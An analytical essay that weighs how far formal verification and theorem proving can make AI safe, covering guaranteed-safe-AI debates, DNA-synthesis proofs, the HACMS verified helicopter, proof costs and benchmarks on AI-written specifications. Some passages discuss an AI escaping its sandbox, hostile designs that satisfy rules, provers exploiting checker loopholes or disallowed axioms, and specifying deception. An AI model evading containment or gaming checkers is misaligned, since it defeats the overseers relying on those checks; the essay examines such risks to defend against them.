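They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate models of the world. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker's model only has to be right about one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan that might. The attacker's model may also be encoded in a network's weights in a form that nobody can use for a proof.

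Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify the world as they find it. No method can verify every possible program, but nobody needs to run them all. Chip designers already follow rules that keep the messy physics of silicon within predictable limits, and he thinks builders of other systems could do the same. He suggests encoding the rules for safe bridges in Lean, so that anyone could check whether a new design obeys them.

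This argument is persuasive for chips and bridges in ordinary use. But the rules for bridges were written for engineers who want the bridge to stand up. An AI system with the goal of making a bridge collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down, and the proof that the design obeys the rules would be valid. Designing for verification makes proofs easier to obtain, but it helps against a hostile designer only if the rules exclude every harmful design.

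Ammann accepts that the approach suits only areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what a particular person will do. Where the model is uncertain, a controller can help by comparing the real system with the model's predictions and switching to a simpler backup if they diverge, while recovery is still possible. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That seems unfair, since a guarantee that depends on an assumption is worth more when somebody checks the assumption. However, the backup has to act before the harm becomes irreversible. There is more room for error with a power grid, where an operator can reconnect a section, than with a virus, which nobody can recall after its release.

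Hatfield-Dodds has a better complaint, which is that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that the agenda is feasible, but urgent guarantees for advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. He admits that the two arguments often come from different people. Still, narrowing the scope makes the approach more believable but less valuable.

### Proving that synthesized DNA is harmless

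Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines, which assemble DNA to order, to operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds uses this example to show how much such a proof can require. He takes it to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he calls "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

A proof of that claim would have to cover every person who might come into contact with the DNA and every way it might affect them. The sequence might code for a virus, or somebody might insert it into a human cell with a gene-editing tool. Dickson thinks the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do is to simulate it in a whole human body for years. The most advanced cell simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one deliberately minimal cell. A year contains 26,280 periods of 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating one body for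 a year would therefore take nearly 10¹⁸ such simulations, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and never affected each other.

Ammann proposes a narrower test. To guarantee that a virus will not infect people, a checker could pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each model would need to include only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. With, say, 20 viral proteins and 5,000 surface proteins, there would be 100,000 pairs to model, which is a lot of work but far less than running 10¹⁸ simulations. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too. Ammann accepts this for the sake of caution and admits that the whole scheme is too hard for current technology. The test would also miss toxins that do harm without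 any virus entering a cell, and because it checks proteins in pairs, it could miss several that work together.

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant an automatic system to decide which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. If W is the list, the specification is roughly:

```
for every request r and every sequence s:
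    if the machine makes s in response to r, then s is in W
```

This is a claim about software and hardware, not biology, and better theorem provers could help establish it. Hatfield-Dodds's reading was still reasonable, because the 2023 paper described design programs that would release only designs "provably safe for humans".

The list leaves every biological judgment to the board. If the board approves only sequences that biologists already understand, the machine will be little use for new research. If it approves many short pieces, somebody may be able to join them into something dangerous, so the board has to consider combinations too. A list of forbidden pathogens, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests, would restrict research less but would miss any pathogen that nobody has thought of. Theorem proving can therefore produce restrictions that AI systems can't bypass, at least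 through the machine's software, but biologists have to decide which sequences to restrict.

### Making developers use proofs

Even a perfect system of proofs offers no protection against an AI system that runs without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug regulation, in which a company must convince experts that a drug is safe before selling it. For AI, the enforcement would be automatic. Governments would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs only code with a proof of compliance.

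Hatfield-Dodds denies that verified tools can replace work on AI safety. Developers would have strong reasons to resist relying only on such tools, and he doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Some valuable work would still require unverified AI systems, and people would need to make those systems safe. He also thinks that a policy of confining AI systems to answering questions is unstable, because a user can repeatedly ask one for the best next action and have a robot carry it out.

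Omohundro replies that a tool which accepts only formal problems, and returns only solutions with proofs, can do whatever people need without having goals of its own. But he worries that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be able to cause harm. That would make enforcement much harder, because regulators could no longer focus on a few large data centres.

Outsiders would also need to know that a proof describes the machine they are dealing with. Dickson points out that a DNA synthesizer could have a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect, and that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't see which system is running. He expects that verification would require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These help stop someone from swapping in a different system,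 but as Ammann says, they rely on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

Proofs might also make it easier for rival companies or countries to agree on rules. Ammann hopes they could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A laboratory might show that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing power without revealing its methods. That would remove one reason to refuse a rule, though someone would still have to propose it and persuade the others to sign.

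### What better provers would add

Better theorem proving directly strengthens the premise about finding proofs, which has improved the most since 2023. It adds little to the premise about checking, because a simple checker on secure hardware works equally well however capable the prover is. It helps a little with deployment by making compliance easier, but it does not give anyone the power to enforce a rule.

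Progress in theorem proving helps the modelling premise least. A prover can derive the consequences of a biological model, and may expose a contradiction in it, but it can't discover that a protein is toxic or decide which risks are acceptable. Ammann expects AI assistants to help people write models and specifications and to find counterexamples to them. They may well do so, but that work takes scientific knowledge and judgement as well as skill at proving theorems. Dickson thinks AI systems will help decisively with modelling only once they are far more capable than people, which would be too late.

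Made-up probabilities can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the four premises are independent, and their chances of holding are 90% for finding proofs, 95% for checking them, 20% for modelling and 30% for deployment. The argument then has about a 5.1% chance of being right. Perfect provers would raise that to 5.7%, while raising the modelling premise from 20% to 30% would bring it to 7.7%. Someone much more optimistic about modelling will get a higher total, but better provers will still add little if the first premise is already close to certain.

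These figures apply to the strong argument, in which proofs keep a superintelligent system under control. A proof that a web server has no exploitable bugs needs a much smaller model of the world and does not depend on every AI developer agreeing to the same rules.

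## What verified software would do for AI risk

Using theorem proving to secure the ordinary software around AI systems is a more modest goal than using it to prove the AI systems themselves safe. This software includes the operating systems, encryption libraries and remote-login programs that data centres and power grids depend on. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would probably have to break into other computers to copy itself or to get more computing power. A criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital has to break in too. Both would have fewer ways in if somebody had proved this software secure.

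Many break-ins exploit a gap between what a program is specified to do and what its code actually does. In a buffer overflow, a program sets aside room for 100 characters, an attacker sends 200, and the extra ones overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker can use this to run their own instructions on the computer. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the related example of Heartbleed, a missing check in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read secret keys without leaving a trace. A proof of memory safety, meaning that a program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, rules out this whole class of attack.

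Verified software can still be attacked in other ways. The specification may allow something harmful, or the attacker may use a side channel, which is a physical effect that the specification ignores, such as the time a computation takes. Someone can also trick an employee into handing over a password. Verification is therefore one layer of defence alongside monitoring, access controls and physical security. A vastly superhuman AI system might get past all of them, but verified software could slow down the less capable systems that come first.

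AI also changes how much protection is worth paying for. A power company that expects only human attackers may reasonably settle for much weaker protection than verified software, but it should spend more if an AI system could attack every grid in the country at once.

### A verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of protection on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Professional hackers attacked a small quadcopter before and after researchers rebuilt its software. Each time, they had six weeks and access to the source code and design documents, but they weren't allowed to touch the vehicle. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Before the rebuild, the hackers took control of the quadcopter in mid-air and locked out its operator.

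The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They proved that the software was memory-safe, that it ignored messages that were malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motors. This time the hackers failed. That result doesn't show how much the proofs mattered, because the original quadcopter had no security at all, and a careful rewrite without proofs might have kept the hackers out too.

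In the next, harder test, the researchers installed an ordinary, unverified copy of Linux on the quadcopter to run a camera program, and used the seL4 kernel to isolate it from the verified software on the same computer. They then gave the hackers full control of the Linux side. The hackers destroyed the camera program, but in six weeks they could not escape their partition or disrupt the flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar attack that the team staged in February 2017 on a full-sized Boeing helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. In 2013 hackers could have crashed the same helicopter or sent it anywhere.

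The isolation in these tests relied on several proofs about seL4:

- Functional correctness: everything that the kernel's 10,000 lines of C code can do is something its specification predicts.
- Integrity: no component can change data unless the access policy allows it.
- Authority confinement: no component can ever gain more access than the policy gives it.
- Confidentiality: no component can learn about another without permission, except possibly through timing, which the proof doesn't cover.

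Nobody proved that the helicopter as a whole was secure. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the link between the proofs and the overall security analysis as informal.

Developers who run an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for untrusted programs, face much the same problem as the HACMS researchers, because the agent may control everything inside it and look for a way out. HACMS is encouraging evidence that a verified sandbox could contain such an agent, although a few people working for six weeks can try far fewer attacks than a large number of AI agents.

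A sandbox also has to be configured correctly. Some of the incidents with AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026 involved misconfigured test environments, which a proof about code does not prevent. The seL4 team faced a similar danger, because a system like the quadcopter's has tens of thousands of internal objects and access rights, and a mistake in them can create a security vulnerability. The team wrote a program that generates these settings from a description of which components may communicate, and proved that the settings match the description, though somebody still has to write the description correctly.

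Compilers, which turn source code into instructions a machine can run, provide better evidence that the proofs themselves make a difference. In 2011 John Regehr reported that his tool Csmith had found 325 bugs in various C compilers by feeding them randomly generated programs. Csmith also found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but Fisher and colleagues explain that these were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware. CompCert's proof covered the middle stages of translation. Csmith found bugs in those stages in every other compiler it tested, but found none in CompCert after six years of processor time.

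### The price of a proof

Few companies have followed these examples, mainly because verification is expensive. Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, while proving it correct took another eleven, and the team spent nine more on tools and methods. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that this came to 23 lines of proof and half a day of work for every line of code. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, and that users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

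Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He expected AI systems to write proofs without expert guidance within a few years. He also expected AI to increase the demand for proofs, because people are producing more AI-written code than they want to review by hand. He thought the hard part would then be writing the right specification, though this is still much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

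*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far prices have fallen. It reports that verifying seL4 involves roughly 70,000 to 140,000 separate proof goals and that one AI prover costs an average of $12.60 per problem. At that price, the total would be between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, compared with $4 million for twenty person-years at an assumed $200,000 each. Some AI systems now cost a dollar per goal for easier proofs, which would bring the total down to between $70,000 and $140,000 if it applied to every goal.

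These figures probably understate the cost of verifying a new kernel. They assume that an AI system can prove goals from seL4 as easily as the problems used to calculate the average price, and that somebody has already broken the work into goals. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* showed language models failing to prove a representative seL4 theorem, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant. The proofs also have to be updated as the kernel changes.

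### Passing tests and proving code

AI systems learned to write code that passes tests well before they could prove it correct. Passing tests is weak evidence that code is secure. A program that goes wrong on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but an attacker will deliberately look for an input that makes it fail.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, give an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions was meant to list every rearrangement of a sequence that leaves no item in its original place, but it compared each candidate with the sorted sequence instead of the original. The bug had no effect on sequences that were already sorted, and SymPy's tests passed. A one-line specification in Lean excludes the bug, and the sequence [1, 0] is enough to prove that the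 old code violates that specification.

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often code that passes its tests can also be proved correct. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 to write small functions in Lean for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. If a function passed its tests, the same model got up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, up to 50 to prove it wrong.

| Outcome (number of tasks) | Verina: Opus 4.6 | Verina: GPT-5.1 | VeriBench: Opus 4.6 | VeriBench: GPT-5.1 |
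|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Failed tests | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |

On Verina, Opus 4.6 wrote 142 functions that passed their tests but proved only 29 of them correct (about 20%). On VeriBench, it proved one of 60. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved functions are probably correct, so the gap reflects the models' ability to write proofs rather than bugs in their code. The set-up was also restrictive, limiting each answer to 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words).

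Newer systems have closed most of this gap for small programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that nine earlier models had between them solved 25.4% of the Verina tasks. By August 2026, *P³* (2026) reported 74.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 when the model planned each program and its proof together. An October paper, *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), reports solve rates of up to 100% on two of its five benchmarks, one of them Verina. These systems worked under different conditions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

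Proofs have also become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, another verification benchmark, in a median of three minutes and for about a dollar each. The company behind the paper sells verification and says it doesn't yet know how well the method will work on customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

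AI agents still have difficulty writing and verifying larger programs. *Vero* (2026) tested them on 43 small software projects, each with several modules. The best agent completed 27, and there were 10 that no agent completed. The agents could prove individual statements well enough but had trouble organising a whole project. The benchmark also leaves out most concurrent programs, which run several processes at once and are common in operating systems and servers.

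Some companies already use verified code in products. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a component in an Amazon Web Services product that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy. It has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof and generates one common kind of noise more than twice as fast as an unverified alternative. Engineers are also using Lean to verify a new version of Microsoft's main encryption library while other engineers write it. Kleppmann's forecast about proof-writing is coming true sooner than he expected, but a few projects at very large companies don't yet make verification mainstream.

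### How a checked proof can mislead

Even a valid proof can give false confidence about a program. Most software is written in languages such as Python or C, so someone usually has to translate it into the proof assistant's language, and the proof is about the translation. If the translation assumes that the program always finishes, the proof doesn't show whether the original can hang. An AI system that struggles with a complicated program may also replace it with a simpler one and prove that correct, even though the bugs were in the complicated parts. Engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, but then they are relying on tests again.

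Some proof assistants let users switch off their safeguards. In ACL2, a user can mark code as trusted and then get the system to accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 3. Lean can run other people's code while it compiles a file, which is one reason strict checkers such as comparator are useful. Developers of Agda, another proof assistant, keep a public list of bugs that let someone prove a false statement. In early 2026 it had 9 open and 74 closed entries.

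A proof may also rely on an axiom that its reader would not accept. When Lwin excluded proofs with disallowed axioms, Claude Opus 5's score without special tools fell from 100 to 89 on 100 software-verification tasks. These weaknesses matter more as AI systems write more of the proofs, because training on a checker's verdicts rewards whatever the checker accepts, including tricks.

Every proof depends on assumptions. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, April 2026) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a common file-compression program. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs. In 105 million runs the verified code made no memory errors, according to an excerpt in jmason.ie's post of the same title (2026). The fuzzing did find two other bugs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification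 had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

The proofs therefore held, and both bugs were outside what they covered. But a flaw in the runtime could affect every program that uses it. Developers can verify the runtime too, though they would still depend on the hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof about a program's code would not normally rule this out.

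### Attackers and defenders

Omohundro expects malicious actors to exploit every flaw in today's software as AI systems for cyberattack improve, and he sees this as a reason to verify software quickly. But AI systems that can prove software correct can also find flaws, since a proof attempt often gets stuck at the point where the program goes wrong.

Engineers already use proof tools to find flaws. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that a team of AI agents proved over 1,200 theorems about three real codebases with almost no human help, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formally verifying a blockchain uncovered bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. In both cases the people who found the bugs wanted to fix them, but an attacker with the same tools and access to the same code could have found them first.

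Better bug-finding alone may not favour defenders. Suppose a program has 40 exploitable bugs, its developers have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, and attackers have a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. Each bug then has a 5% chance of letting an attacker in, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. If the developers' chance of fixing each bug rises to 99%, the chance of a break-in is still about 18%. Developers also can't tell when they have found the last bug. A proof of memory safety rules out every memory-safety bug, including any that nobody has found, and it needs no new specification because the definition of memory safety is much the same for every program.

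Attackers can use a new tool on the day it appears, while defenders have to fix or rewrite their software and persuade people to install it. Fisher and colleagues advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. A hospital may therefore have to replace old software to benefit from better provers. Many hospitals will take years to do so, and attackers may gain more than defenders in the meantime.

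Defenders can shorten this period by starting with the programs that protect everything else. Fisher and colleagues suggest operating-system kernels, compilers, web browsers, file systems and encryption. The helicopter's Linux partition remained insecure, but this didn't endanger the flight because the kernel underneath was verified. If a few widely used programs could protect the rest in this way, defenders would have much less work than if they had to verify all the world's software.

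Attackers also don't need proofs. They can find bugs by fuzzing programs until they crash, and once they have a way in, they have no use for a theorem about the program. Defenders need to know that no way in exists, so the ability to prove software correct helps them more than it helps attackers. But making a general-purpose model better at proofs may also make it better at finding and exploiting flaws. Funders can avoid most of this problem by paying for verified replacements for widely used programs, which protect users without making any model a better attacker.

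## Why missing specifications limit the benefit of cheap proofs

Verifying a program requires both a specification and a proof, and better theorem provers mainly reduce the work of proving. Suppose a program takes 2 months to specify and 20 months to prove correct. If proving becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 22 months to 4, saving 18 months. A second tenfold speedup brings the total to 2.2 months, saving about two months, and a third brings it to 2.02, saving about five days. If nobody can write the specification, faster proving saves nothing. In the formula for differential safety value, σ (the share of the benefit that people can reach with existing specifications) then stays low however good the provers become.

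AI agents already run into this limit. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested agents on issues from real software projects. An agent working without a specification resolved 85.0% of them, and asking it to write its own specification and prove that its code met that specification did not help. Given a correct specification, it resolved 94.0% to 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. Some of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification still raised the resolution rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points for an agent that already knew this. Writing proofs was not the main difficulty, since requiring a finished proof changed the results of agents that wrote their own specifications by at most 1.6 points.

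### What a sorting specification leaves out

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the sorting specification "the output is in increasing order". Adding "and contains the same items" excludes that program, but an engineer still has to define "the same items". If it means only that every item in the input appears somewhere in the output and vice versa, a program may turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and lose a duplicate. The specification has to count:

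```
for every input list x, with y = sort(x):
    y is in increasing order
    every item occurs in y exactly as often as in x
```

Many engineers would stop here. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, deliberately write specifications in this style, which relate outputs to inputs and leave out crashes and the use of memory. But a customer could still reject a program that meets this specification, for several reasons:

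- **Running time.** The program could try every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years.
- **Ties.** If a clinic sorts its patients by surname, the program may shuffle all the Smiths, who were previously in order of appointment.
- **Side effects.** The program could send a copy of the list to a stranger before returning the right answer.
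- **The meaning of "order".** Swedish dictionaries put å after z, but an English reader would look for it next to a.

The engineer can add a clause for each of these, but every clause makes the specification longer and harder to review. The kernel accepts a valid proof at every stage, even when an empty list satisfies the specification, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the specification is complete.

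A specification can also demand too much. If the engineer requires ties to keep their original order, the specification excludes some fast sorting methods that would suit a customer who doesn't care about the order. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct specification as one that allows every behaviour the user intends and no others. No program can check this on its own, because only the user knows what they intend.

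### Systems without a natural specification

Sorting is an easy case because people roughly agree on what they want. Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, thinks most software is different. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds imagines that aliens will destroy humanity unless it produces a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. He thinks humanity would manage because CompCert has already shown how to verify a compiler, and he bets that the work would cost less than a series of superhero films, or about $2.3 billion. He argues that nobody would know where to start if the aliens asked for a verified web browser, because nobody has a precise definition of what a browser should do. The University of Washington's lecture slides *L23 PLSE Research* also state that "browsers don't have simple specs".

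According to Galois, the most useful specifications tend to have five characteristics:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- People can reason about the system by reading them.
- They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else.
- The system's designers and users agree with them.
- They change little when the system changes.

Compilers, operating-system kernels, parsers (programs that read data in a fixed format) and cryptographic libraries fit this description well. For a compiler, the specification is that the translated program behaves like the original. These are the fields where formal verification has succeeded. Browsers fit badly because they must display countless badly written pages the way people expect, and they change every few weeks. Fisher and colleagues put browsers on their list of programs to verify first, but if Galois is right, engineers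 can't verify a whole browser however much they spend.

Most systems have informal specifications, often several that contradict each other. Clients have given Galois specifications ranging from two slides to a 7,000-page document. When its engineers find that a system departs from the document, the client may say the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago. When the engineers ask whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, clients often say they have never thought about it. Writing a formal specification would force clients to make many decisions they have not yet needed to make.

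Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel (a small operating-system kernel such as seL4) and then get stuck for lack of specifications. Those proofs would still be valuable, because almost none of the compilers and kernels in use today are verified.

### Why PDF resisted specification

PDF should be one of the easier cases because the PDF Association maintains a written standard and engineers can learn from a huge number of documents and reader programs. Galois spent several years trying to formalize the format for SafeDocs, a DARPA project. Galois engineers worked closely with the PDF Association and built a new language for describing file formats.

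The difficulty arises because people tend to blame the PDF reader, not the program that created the file, when a document doesn't open. Every reader therefore tries to repair files that break the standard, and each does so slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file in different ways. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois's engineers could identify some files as valid and some as malicious, but for most, they couldn't tell whether the file was good or bad.

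Galois admits that the resulting specification was neither descriptive (matching what PDF readers actually do) nor normative (defining what they ought to do). PDF readers behave differently from one another, so no descriptive specification can match them all. A normative specification could follow the written standard, but a reader that enforced it strictly would refuse many documents that people want to open. A more lenient specification would have to define the right repair for each kind of broken file, and there is no consensus on those repairs. Better theorem provers could not have solved this problem, because nobody had agreed on what to prove.

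### Ranking safety properties by how easy they are to specify

The following ranking runs from the easiest property to the hardest. It is a judgement, not the result of a measurement.

| Property | What the specification needs | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A program makes no memory errors | One definition that suits nearly every program | Very little; Rust's compiler already checks this for most Rust code |
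| A bank transfer neither creates nor destroys money | An equation between the balances before and after | Exceptions such as fees |
| An encryption library computes the right function | A formal version of the published standard | Most standards are in prose |
| One program can't read another's data | A general rule and a list of who may read what | Somebody has to get the list right |
| A browser displays pages correctly | A definition of "correctly" | People don't agree on one |
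| An AI agent does only what its user authorised | A formal account of what each request permits | Users rarely state the limits of a request |
| An AI system does not deceive its user | Definitions of what the system believes and what it wants the user to believe | Nobody knows how to define these for a neural network |

The banking rule ranks high because it is short and accountants already agree on it. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, describes such conservation rules as unusually well suited to specification.

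Even verified encryption software can have defects if its specification is poor. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that built a large collection of verified security software. A defect still got into the code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Ordinary tests and human review of the specifications caught what the proofs had missed. The paper suggests that standards bodies could prevent such defects by publishing machine-readable specifications alongside the prose ones.

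Deception is much harder to specify. An engineer might start by requiring that everything the system tells its user be true. This requirement is too strict, because an honest mistake would violate it, and also too weak, because a system can mislead people with true statements. It could truthfully report that a used car passed its last inspection and leave out that the brakes have failed since. A better specification would forbid the system from saying anything in order to make the user believe something the system takes to be false. An engineer would then have to define "in order to" and "takes to be false" in terms of the numbers inside a neural network. Some alignment researchers are trying to define such concepts mathematically, but nobody has a definition an engineer could use here.

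Engineers can verify substitute properties, for example that every document an assistant cites exists in a given database. This rules out invented citations but not misleading summaries of real documents.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more optimistic about how much people can formalize, and sees no reason in principle why even love couldn't be formalized. He may be right, but a formal language can express many definitions of deception, just as it can express many versions of PDF. People would still have to choose one, and if they chose poorly, a system could be proved honest under that definition and still deceive them.

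### What partial specifications can do

An incomplete specification can still be useful. Engineers can prove that a browser makes no memory errors without specifying everything the browser should do. Appel explains in *Modular Verification for Computer Security* that they can also isolate an unverified program behind a verified protection mechanism. The HACMS quadcopter ran its copy of Linux this way. A verified kernel could likewise stop a hijacked browser from reading the user's other files, but it could not protect passwords the user types into the browser.

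Engineers have another reason to stop before a specification is complete. The essay *using formal methods*, on Hillel Wayne's website, says that getting a specification from 95% correct to 99% takes a lot more work than getting it from 85% to 95%, and recommends stopping while the returns are still high. This is good advice when bugs cause trouble by accident, but it is riskier against an attacker, or an AI system trying to get round a restriction, because either may search for exactly what the specification leaves out.

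### Lahiri's proposal: intent formalization

People could produce many more specifications if AI systems did most of the writing. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research proposes that AI translate what users want into specifications that a computer can check. Lahiri thinks this will determine whether AI makes software more reliable or just produces more of it.

He gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Most AI systems will write a program that keeps one copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A user who wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once would expect [1, 3, 4]. Both programs look sensible, so a user who doesn't read the code may never notice the misunderstanding.

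Lahiri does not want a full formal specification for every program. He describes four levels, and users can choose one according to how much reliability they need:

- **Tests** give the right output for particular inputs.
- **Code contracts** are conditions that the program checks while it runs.
- **Logical contracts** are conditions that a verifier proves for every possible input.
- **Domain-specific languages** let people describe a task so completely that a computer can generate a correct program from the description.

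He thinks the main obstacle is checking whether a specification is right. In an earlier paper, *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), he argued that no algorithm can ensure that a specification is right, but that people can test it before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept a correct output and reject the same output after a small change. For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [1, 2]. A specification that requires only increasing order accepts both, so it fails the test.

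This kind of testing found a real case of the empty-list mistake. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that lists the elements two arrays have in common, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every item in the output to be in both arrays but didn't require the output to include every shared item, so a program that returned an empty list would have satisfied it. The tests also found several other faulty or mislabelled specifications that people had missed.

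With TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, users answer questions about cases where possible programs give different results. If someone wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, the question may be whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering "no" means the user doesn't want repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark tasks, but the improvement was large given that developers only had to answer a few questions.

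Results for larger tasks are more mixed. Specifications written by language models caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. 3DGen used AI agents to translate written standards for 20 network formats into a formal language, from which it produced verified parsers. These formats were probably easier than PDF because a network program can discard a malformed message, whereas users get annoyed when a PDF reader refuses to open a file.

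### How good AI-written specifications are

The best model's success rate at writing specifications ranges from about 20% in one study to almost 99% in another. Some of the low figures are misleading. Yang and colleagues asked six models to write specifications in Rocq for 164 small programming tasks. An AI prover then tried to show that each specification accepted about 756 correct outputs per task, and the researchers also checked each specification against ten wrong outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 46 tasks, or 28%. But when given specifications written by human experts, the prover could show that only 50 of the 164 accepted all the correct outputs. The low score therefore reflects the prover's limits at least as much as the quality of the models' specifications.

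Newer models did far better on similar tasks in Lean. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tested AI agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 91.3% of them in a single run with a simple prompt, and for 98.8% in at least one of several runs. The agents judged which specifications were valid, but Sosso and colleagues checked Claude's judgments and found them reliable.

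The human-written specifications for CLEVER were worse. Sosso and colleagues found 80 of the 161 arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. A typical mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, "if the list has items, the output is the largest" becomes "the list has items, and the output is the largest", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Another 13 tasks had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading, and the AI systems never used the benchmark's reading.

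Proofs did not reliably expose these mistakes. Claude wrote programs for 34 of the faulty specifications and proved that the programs met them. To find a mistake in a specification, people generally have to examine the specification itself.

AI systems are worse at writing faithful specifications when they also see a faulty program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a written requirement and a C program that did not meet it, without telling them that the program was wrong. A faithful specification would have made verification fail. Only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs received one, and GPT-5.5 (26.0%) did only slightly better than the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini (24.6%). GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that the faulty program satisfied, 27 of which copied the program's wrong behaviour.

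The true success rate is probably higher than a quarter. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and their automatic method could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 correct, while the automatic method found only 7. But copying mistakes is still a danger, because engineers often want to verify existing programs. If a sorting program mistakenly drops duplicates, an AI system may write a specification that requires it to drop them, and the proof will then succeed.

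Models also struggle to specify large projects. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on writing specifications for 500 issues from real Python projects. The best, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, succeeded on 20.2%, and most failures came from misunderstanding how parts of a project depend on each other. That model is now about a year old, and newer ones may well understand large projects better. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote faithful specifications for 77.8% of 581 programming-contest tasks, while other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%.

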